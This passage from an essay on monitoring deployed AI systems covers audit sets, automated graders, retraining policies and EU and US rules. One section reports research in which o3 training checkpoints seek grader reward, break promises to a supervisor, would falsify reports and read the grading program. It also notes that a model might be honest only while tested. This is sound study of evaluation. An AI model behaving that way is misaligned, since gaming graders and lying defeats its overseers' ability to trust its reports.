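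Over two weeks, the participants rated 71 conversations a second time. Their trust ratings changed, mostly downwards (p = 0.045), and they explained that they had checked other sources or looked at the options again. This is weak evidence, because there were only eight participants and they rated several qualities, but it suggests how an immediate rating could be too favourable.

OpenAI's target may also have changed in part. OpenAI wrote that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it hadn't seen as much a year earlier. An agreeable tone that does little harm in a conversation about holiday plans can be dangerous in one about stopping medication, so it became less acceptable as the uses changed. OpenAI has since said it will test for sycophancy before each release and block a release over qualitative concerns even when A/B tests look good. Zhang and colleagues describe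 later over-corrections, citing a newspaper report from August 2025 about the day ChatGPT "went cold".

### Automated graders

Many developers now get their labels by having a language model grade another system's outputs. The grader can label every case immediately, so labels are no longer late or scarce, but its grades can differ from what the designers want.

*Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) examined a system that held oral-style exams by chat and graded students during the conversation. When another language model graded the complete transcripts by the same rules, it gave the same grade in only 35% of cases and came within one grade in 80%. Regrading the complete transcripts with the original model showed that the difference came from the method of grading. The deployed grader had given the top grade too easily because it didn't sufficiently discount good answers that students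 gave only after detailed follow-up questions.

The two authors then graded ten of the exams themselves. One was more lenient than either of the automated re-graders, while the other, who had designed the system and its marking scheme, was stricter. Their disagreement makes the intended label uncertain, since a team that compared the grader with only one of them could reach a different conclusion about its leniency depending on which one it chose. A drift detector would not detect the grader's leniency if it stayed the same every week.

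Language models used as graders can also weigh criteria differently from people. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) compared language models' judgments of code with software developers'. The models differed significantly from the developers on six of 11 themes that closely match established criteria for good software. For example, the models more often gave too little weight to clarity when judging edits to existing code.

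*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports that moving to a new version of a grading model could change its verdicts even though the intended standard stayed the same. The direction and size of the effect differed between proposals and code reviews, and switching to a different family of models was at least as disruptive. An error monitor would register such a switch as real drift, and automatic retraining would then fit the system to the new grader's verdicts.

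The owners can at least record the date of any switch they make and compare it with the date of the alarm. But keeping the same version isn't a complete safeguard because, according to the paper, the model behind a provider's fixed version name may still change.

### Models that learn to please the grader

In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The model may also learn to work out what the grader rewards, which Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. In one of their examples, a user asks for a random odd number, but a stray block of text indicates that a grader rewards even ones. The model works this out and answers 4.

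Reward-seeking is usually invisible in a model's behaviour. If the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that aims to please the grader acts just like one that aims to do what the developers want. To separate the two, Højmark and colleagues changed what a model believed about the grader. They trained two copies of it on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred a certain style of code and users preferred the opposite. In the other's, the preferences were reversed. They then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and measured

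grader gap = share of code in style f when the grader prefers f and users don't − share in style f when users prefer f and the grader doesn't

A model that ignores both parties has a gap of zero, and one that always follows the grader's preference has a gap of 100 percentage points. The documents must include the opposing preference because, if they said only that the grader liked a style, a model might infer that users would like it too and adopt it for that reason.

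Højmark and colleagues applied this method to four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different stages of one training run without safety training. On average over 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader, whether the documents set it against the users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law. When the documents set two of those other parties against each other, the gap between the two changed comparatively little.

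They then tested honesty instead of coding style. The model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a file-editing tool, but it can't complete its task without the tool. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
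| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version had broken its promise about as often before it learned from any documents. Learning that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty therefore made little difference while the grader rewarded finishing the task. The lying almost stopped when the model learned that the grader rewarded honesty. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

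The method also worked reasonably well on models whose aims the researchers knew. The accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, describes three models they trained, one each to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party for all three, but on three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The average grader gap was 86 points for a model that another organisation had trained to cheat on coding tests, and 33 for the original model.

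These results matter for monitoring because they make a good score weaker evidence. A monitor that counts completed tasks would record most of the late version's broken promises as successes. A test for honesty would help, but a reward-seeking model that recognised the test might be honest only while taking it. People who comment on a website don't usually know which comments the reviewers will sample, but a model may be able to tell when something is checking its work. Højmark and colleagues count a monitor in a deployed system as a kind of grader.

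Reward-seeking could also make it harder to change a model's target. If developers tell a model about a new rule but leave the old grader in place, a reward-seeking model has a reason to stick with whatever it thinks the grader still rewards, while a model that aims to follow their wishes has a reason to follow the rule. The experiment didn't test this directly, since the researchers trained the beliefs into the models.

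The evidence comes from a single training run, mostly from short coding tasks, and from versions without safety training, so it doesn't show how often released models behave this way. Training on the documents may also have changed the models in ways the researchers didn't intend. The trend appeared during training, so it doesn't imply that a model with fixed parameters becomes more reward-seeking after release.

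Monitoring can still be useful despite these results, because the owners can record more than the final score. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, the early and late versions of o3 mentioned the grader in their written reasoning in about 30% of cases, and some versions searched for the grading program and read it. A monitor that tracks which files a model opens could detect that kind of search, but not a model that acts on its beliefs about the grader without writing them down or looking anything up. Højmark and colleagues suggest that developers could also measure the grader gap repeatedly during training, since a sudden rise might indicate that the grader had begun to reward something they didn't want. They haven't yet tested whether this works.

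## How to notice that the target has moved

A monitoring system can detect a change of target only if it records something that depends on what the designers want now. Ordinary reviews of the comment filter barely met this condition after the designers changed their minds about pile-ons. If one review in 1,000 followed the new rule, the website would have needed 100,000 reviews for a 95% chance of getting at least one label that reflected the change. If the designers had labelled comments themselves, without error, 99 labels would have been enough for the same chance.

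### Audit sets

An audit set is a fixed set of cases that designers relabel at intervals, according to what they want at the time rather than the handbook. If they have changed their minds about 3% of comments, the chance that a random sample of n comments includes at least one of that 3% is 1 − 0.97^n. This chance passes 95% at n = 99. At a minute per comment, one designer could label all 99 in under two hours.

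In practice people contradict themselves. Suppose designers give 5% of comments a different label the second time even when their standards haven't moved. Five disagreements in 99 comments would then mean nothing. After the change of mind about pile-ons, the share of disagreements rises to about 8%, so the audit has to tell 8% from 5%. The number of comments this takes is

n = ( (1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀) )²

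where p₀ is 0.05 and p₁ is 0.08. The constant 1.645 sets the false alarm rate at 5% in a one-sided test, and 0.842 sets the power at 80%. The result is about 380 comments, or more than six hours of a designer's time.

This calculation assumes that the designers know how often they contradict themselves. If they have to estimate it from an earlier round of the same size, each round needs about 830 comments. They can avoid the estimate by looking at the direction of the disagreements. When only chance is at work, changes from "acceptable" to "harassment" should be about as common as changes the other way, whereas the decision about pile-ons adds changes in one direction only. If a and b are the numbers of changes in each direction, the test statistic is

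z = (a − b) / √(a + b)

This is McNemar's test, which *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* uses to decide whether a new model is better than an old one. With about 550 comments, it has the same 80% power. It would miss a change that made the designers stricter about some comments and more lenient about as many others.

Designers can also reread the comments they labelled differently the second time and say which label they stand by. In a set of 380 comments, about 30 would have two different labels, 19 because of slips and 11 because of real changes of mind. If people could reliably recognise their own slips, a much smaller set would be enough. But they may defend whichever label they gave last, so the form shouldn't show which is newer.

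The designers shouldn't see their earlier answers while they label, since they might repeat them just to be consistent, as one participant in the EvalGen study did. A gap of a few months between rounds helps them forget.

The audit's result also depends on what the form shows the designers. If it shows each comment by itself, they will probably call a mildly rude one acceptable, as the reviewers do. The form can reveal the change of mind about pile-ons only if it also shows that four hundred similar comments went to the same person that afternoon. An audit can therefore miss a change that depends on information its organisers didn't think to display.

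The same labels allow three comparisons:

| Compare the designers' new labels with | A difference suggests |
|---|---|
| Their own earlier labels | The target has changed, or the designers are inconsistent |
| The reviewers' labels for the same comments | The handbook, or the way reviewers apply it, doesn't match the intention |
| The filter's verdicts | The filter departs from the intention |

The comparison with reviewers doesn't require anything to have changed, so it can find a label that was wrong from the start, such as health-care costs used in place of medical need. The comparison with the filter gives a rough estimate of the error that the designers care about. If the true error rate is 13%, an audit of 380 comments has a margin of error of about 3.4 percentage points. The audit comments must also stay out of the training data, because a filter trained on them would look better than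 it was.

With a random sample, designers spend most of their time on easy comments. Suppose all the pile-on comments are among the 10% that reviewers find difficult, so that they make up 30% of that group. Even if designers contradict themselves on 20% of the difficult comments, an audit of about 25 difficult comments would have an 80% chance of detecting the change. But it would miss any change in the designers' views on comments that everyone had considered easy, so a sensible audit includes both easy and difficult comments.

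An audit set also goes out of date. Last year's set contains none of the insults that are new this year, so the designers have no earlier judgment of them to reconsider. Adding new comments in every round solves part of this problem. The new comments can't reveal a change of mind until the designers label them again in the next round, but the designers can compare their own labels with the reviewers' straight away.

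If the designers label the set in an audit every three months, an average of six weeks will pass between a change of mind and the next audit. With a 5% false alarm rate per audit, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 19%. That is probably acceptable, because the immediate result of a false alarm here is a meeting and not a new model.

The designers may disagree with each other, which is a harder problem. If the head of safety labels the set in March and the head of product labels it in June, the labels may differ only because those two people disagree. The same people should label every time, or several people should label each comment so that the organisers can measure how much they disagree. If they disagree a lot, the website has no single intended label for those comments, and an audit can't provide one.

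### Dated rules and double labelling

A written rule should have a version number and a date, and each recorded label should include the version the reviewer used. The label's date isn't a reliable substitute, because some reviewers may keep using the old version for weeks. If the grader is automated, each label should also record the grader's instructions and model version.

These tags make an alarm easier to interpret. If the error rate jumps on the day reviewers switch to version 5, the owners know where to look first. The tags also reduce the work of repairing old labels. Suppose version 5 covers pile-ons, and the website has 100,000 labels from version 4. At their usual 100 a day, reviewers would need 1,000 days to redo them all. If a search by time and recipient finds 5,000 comments that might belong to a pile-on, reviewers need only 50 days to redo those. The search works only if the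 website has kept each comment's time and recipient.

At each change of rule, reviewers can also label the same comments under both versions. This would explain the earlier jump from 24% to 32% in harassment labels for comments with a certain phrase, which could have come from the world, the reviewers' care or the rule. Today's reviewers can find out which by relabelling some old and some recent comments:

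| What changed | Old comments, old rule | Old comments, new rule | Recent comments, old rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The world | 24% | 24% | 32% |
| The reviewers' care | 32% | 32% | 32% |
| The rule | 24% | 32% | 24% |

With 500 comments in each group, chance would move each percentage by about two points, so a difference of eight points would usually be clear. Several causes at once would produce a mixture of these patterns. Reviewers who apply both rules to the same comment may let their first answer influence their second, so the website should randomly assign each reviewer only one of the rules.

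Keeping the documents current as the system changes is a separate problem. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) collects the views of experts at three workshops for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Participants asked how to keep technical and policy documents up to date with each other. Facebook's lost guidance on Öcalan is an example of what can go wrong. A numbered list of the rules in force, checked before and after the move to the new review system, might have revealed the gap in 2018.

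Version numbers reflect only the changes that have been written down. If the designers have changed their minds but the handbook is still at version 4, every label will carry the correct version tag and nothing will look wrong.

### Complaints, appeals and overrides

The owners can collect complaints, appeals and overrides without organising an audit, and run an ordinary drift detector on them. They should monitor rates as well as counts. If managers override 20 of the filter's decisions in one month and 40 in the next, they may have changed their minds, or they may have reviewed twice as many decisions. The owners can only tell which if the website records how many decisions the managers reviewed.

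Organisations already monitor similar figures. Solozobov lists rejection rates and the volume of manual reviews among the signals that lenders and fraud teams can use while they wait for labels. The weakness of these signals, according to the paper, is that a gradual change can stay within the range an organisation tolerates.

People who complain aren't a random sample. One participant in the NIST workshops expected people to ignore automatic surveys, or to answer them only when unhappy. Rao and colleagues also cite research suggesting that people may not report a problem if reporting takes too much effort or if they don't know they can. The targets of a pile-on may leave the website, so complaints could fall as the problem gets worse.

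Complaints are therefore more useful for choosing what to show the designers than for estimating how many comments are affected. If 30% of rejected complaints are about pile-ons, designers who read ten at random have a 97% chance of seeing at least one about a pile-on. The designers should say whether they are happy with the outcome, not whether the reviewer applied the handbook correctly. Ten complaints take a few minutes to read, so the designers could do this every week between audits.

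This approach has a gap too, because it can't detect when the designers change their minds about comments that nobody complains about. For example, they might decide that the filter should allow more swearing between friends, but the affected users might have given up appealing long ago. A random audit would still include some of their comments.

### Asking people what has changed

Leest and colleagues propose collecting other departments' knowledge in advance, so that the engineers who watch the monitors have it. Engineers interview experts in each department about events that could make a model outdated, and look through past drops in performance for recurring causes. They then write down each possible event, its likely effect on the inputs, how severe it would be, how long it would last, and how to respond.

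One example is a model that predicts which customers will leave an online shop. The shop might run an advertising campaign that attracts young customers, which changes the inputs but leaves the model valid. Or a competitor might run a campaign that makes the shop's own young customers more likely to leave, which makes the model wrong. A detector that monitors only the inputs would raise an alarm in both cases and could not tell them apart.

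In the proposal, an expert describes each event as a probability distribution. For example, if young customers normally view 10 pages a week, an expert might expect a competitor's campaign to reduce this to 6, give or take 1. After an input monitor raises an alarm, software calculates the probability of the new data under each event and divides it by their probability under normal conditions. The result is the Bayes factor. If young customers now view 7 pages a week, with a standard error of 1, and the normal figure is also uncertain by 1, the Bayes factor is 7.4 in favour of the competitor's campaign. This exceeds the threshold of 5 that Leest and colleagues used in their simulations.

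A wrong guess does less damage if the expert admits to being unsure. An expert who predicted 4 pages, give or take 0.5, would get a Bayes factor of 0.3, which counts against the correct explanation, while one who predicted 4, give or take 3, would get 2.7. In the simulations too, the method could still identify the right event from inaccurate estimates if the stated uncertainty was high enough. Leest and colleagues had not yet tested the method in a real organisation, and one of their open questions is whether it can identify events accurately enough.

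The matching step has a serious limitation in detecting a change of target, because it starts only after the inputs have changed. The designers' new view of pile-ons doesn't change the inputs, so the software would never compare the possible explanations. The list of explanations would also omit any event that no expert had thought of.

The interviews could still help if the engineers also asked people what they want. "Has anything changed?" is probably too vague. It might be better to show each person a few of last month's decisions and ask which they would now want to reverse. The answers depend on memory and on how openly people are willing to speak, particularly if their manager wrote the current rule. The engineers can't reliably estimate from interviews how many comments a change affects, but they can use the answers to help decide which kinds of comment to include in the next audit.

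### Checking automated graders

A language model that grades other models needs its own check whenever the document it grades against changes. In January 2026, for example, Anthropic published a new constitution, which it uses to train its Claude models. The old version was a list of standalone principles, while the new one mostly explains why Claude should act in certain ways and says which aims should generally take priority when they conflict. A grader built around the old list could keep giving consistent scores for a standard that Anthropic had replaced.

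People who know what the new document is meant to achieve can check a grader by judging a sample of answers without seeing the grader's scores. Suppose the grader agreed with such judges on 90% of answers under the old document. An audit of about 70 answers then has an 80% chance of detecting a fall in agreement to 80%. The audit takes about 12 hours if each answer comes from a long conversation that takes ten minutes to read. The sample should focus on subjects that the new document treats differently, because a change that affects only 3% of all answers is as hard to find here as in the comment filter.

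Having the grader mark its own earlier scores against the new document wouldn't replace this check. The aim is to find out whether the grader's reading of the text matches what the designers meant, and the grader can apply only its own reading. People who have used the old document for years can fail in a similar way by applying it from habit. If two people disagree about many answers, the document may be unclear, and the designers should resolve that before they adjust the grader.

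Teams shouldn't wait for new written guidance to check whether the target has moved. The grader's model version, the way people use the system and the designers' own views can all change while the guidance stays the same. OpenAI's guidance already discouraged sycophancy when a GPT-4o update made the model sycophantic, so checking only after new guidance came out would have missed the problem.

### What to do after an alarm

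RAR, the system that *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* describes, chooses between retraining the model, alerting a person and returning to an earlier model. It retrains only if three conditions hold:

1. A drift detector has raised an alarm.
2. Enough recent cases have labels, by default 70% of a window of 2,700 cases.
3. The model's accuracy has fallen by a set amount, usually five percentage points, from its level before the drift.

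If the detector raises an alarm but one of the other conditions is not met, RAR keeps the current model and notifies a person. Meeting the second condition can take a while. If the comment filter's owners counted only reviewed comments, they would need 19 days to collect 1,890 labels after a change.

After retraining, a canary test gives the new model a fifth of the traffic and then all of it. RAR returns to the old model if the new one fails the test or the incoming data appear corrupted. If the data appear corrupted, it also blocks further retraining until they look normal or a time limit expires.

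In tests on 13 data streams, this caution often did more harm than good. When one retraining cost as much as one wrong prediction, either retraining on a schedule or retraining after each alarm had the best average score on every stream. On four streams, RAR beat both of these policies and a policy of never retraining, but only when retraining was more expensive. On the Forest Covertype stream, retraining had to cost between 146 and 1,706 times as much as a wrong prediction. If retraining the comment filter costs $5,000 and a wrong verdict costs $10, the ratio is 500, which is within that range. RAR might still not suit the filter, because the range differed between streams and some had none.

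RAR did retrain less often without a known reason. Over 30 runs on one stream, it retrained 60 times before the change that the experimenters had inserted, compared with 510 times for a method that retrained after every alarm. Some of those retrainings may have been justified, since the original data also contained changes.

None of RAR's three responses suits a change of target. With the pile-ons, the detector raises no alarm and the measured accuracy stays the same, so RAR would carry on. If an audit revealed the change and an engineer retrained the filter by hand, the filter would learn from labels that follow the old handbook. A rollback would restore a model trained for that handbook or an older one. The paper warns that in fields such as credit and health care, an automatic rollback can restore a model whose known faults were the reason for retraining, and it recommends keeping a person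 involved.

A person also has to decide whether the website should act on the change. An audit can show that the designers' answers have changed, but not that the new answers are better. The designers may have labelled the set in the week of a widely reported pile-on and think differently a month later. They may also conclude that the old rule was right and that they had come to apply it less faithfully, in which case the filter should stay as it is. Even if they prefer the new answers, other people may deserve a say, such as the users whose comments the filter would start to remove.

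If the owners adopt the new view, they first write the rule, then reviewers relabel the affected training examples and a sample of recent comments. Engineers retrain the filter only after that. They have to test the new filter on the new labels, because the old labels would favour the old filter. They also have to reset the error monitor's baseline. If the old filter let every pile-on comment through, its measured error rate will jump from 10% to 13% when reviewers switch to the new rule. An alarm at that point would only reflect the rule change, which the owners already know about.

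Writing a rule can take months, as Facebook's consultations on mass harassment did, so the owners may need a temporary measure. Solozobov suggests responses for lenders and fraud teams, including more manual review, a more cautious policy and a decision by a committee. The comment filter's owners could send every suspected pile-on to a human moderator until the new rule is ready. In a companion paper, Solozobov adds that each organisation must decide for itself how weak its evidence must become before it takes a particular action.

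### What the rules require

The main legal duty to monitor AI systems in the European Union is in Article 72 of the AI Act. It applies to providers of high-risk systems, which include systems that judge whether people are creditworthy, so it would cover the lender's model but probably not the comment filter. Under the text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72*, a provider must collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime and follow a written monitoring plan. The data must let the provider evaluate whether the system still meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which cover matters such as accuracy, data quality, record-keeping and human oversight.

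Most of these rules are not yet in effect. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act, partly because technical standards were late. Orrick, a law firm, explains in its *EU AI Act Update* (2026) that the obligations for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring, now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI systems embedded in products, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026). The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a template. Providers won't have to use the template, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

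Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* gives an earlier date for AI in certain regulated products, listing Article 72 as applicable since 2 August 2026. If that is right, the duty to monitor these systems began two years before most of the requirements that the monitoring is supposed to check.

Article 72 doesn't require providers to check whether they still want what they wanted when they designed the system. Under the Act, the provider states the system's intended purpose, and monitoring then checks the system against fixed legal requirements. A provider that changes a system in a way that alters its stated purpose may need a new assessment, but that requires a change to the system. The transitional rules also depend on the system rather than the provider's wishes. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that further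 units of a model already lawfully on the market can avoid the new obligations as long as the model's design stays the same.

A stated purpose is also too broad to reveal most changes of target. The owners of the comment filter would say its purpose is to find harassment both before and after they changed their minds about pile-ons, even though they now count different comments as harassment.

In December 2024, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) finalised guidance on how manufacturers of medical devices that use AI can get advance approval for planned changes. The manufacturer describes the changes, how it will develop and test them, and their possible benefits and risks. It can then make those changes without a new application for each, provided the device keeps the same intended use. Broader draft guidance from January 2025 also covers monitoring after release. Both documents deal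 with changes to the device and its performance, and treat its purpose as settled.

The NIST report sets no requirements. Rao and colleagues divide monitoring into six categories, and the first covers the question "Does the system continue to work as intended?" This is close to asking whether the target has moved, but the report uses it to discuss performance, not whether the intention itself has changed. The obstacles it lists include missing baselines, a lack of reliable labels and the difficulty of detecting drift. It also says that organisations may need long periods of observation to notice changes in preferences, but it doesn't propose a way to measure them.

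The report also leaves open how often organisations should monitor their systems and what should prompt them to re-evaluate them. One workshop participant asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" None of these documents prevents an organisation from doing more. Article 72 lets providers use relevant data from sources other than the businesses that use their systems, so a lender's monitoring plan could include an audit set that its own designers label every three months.
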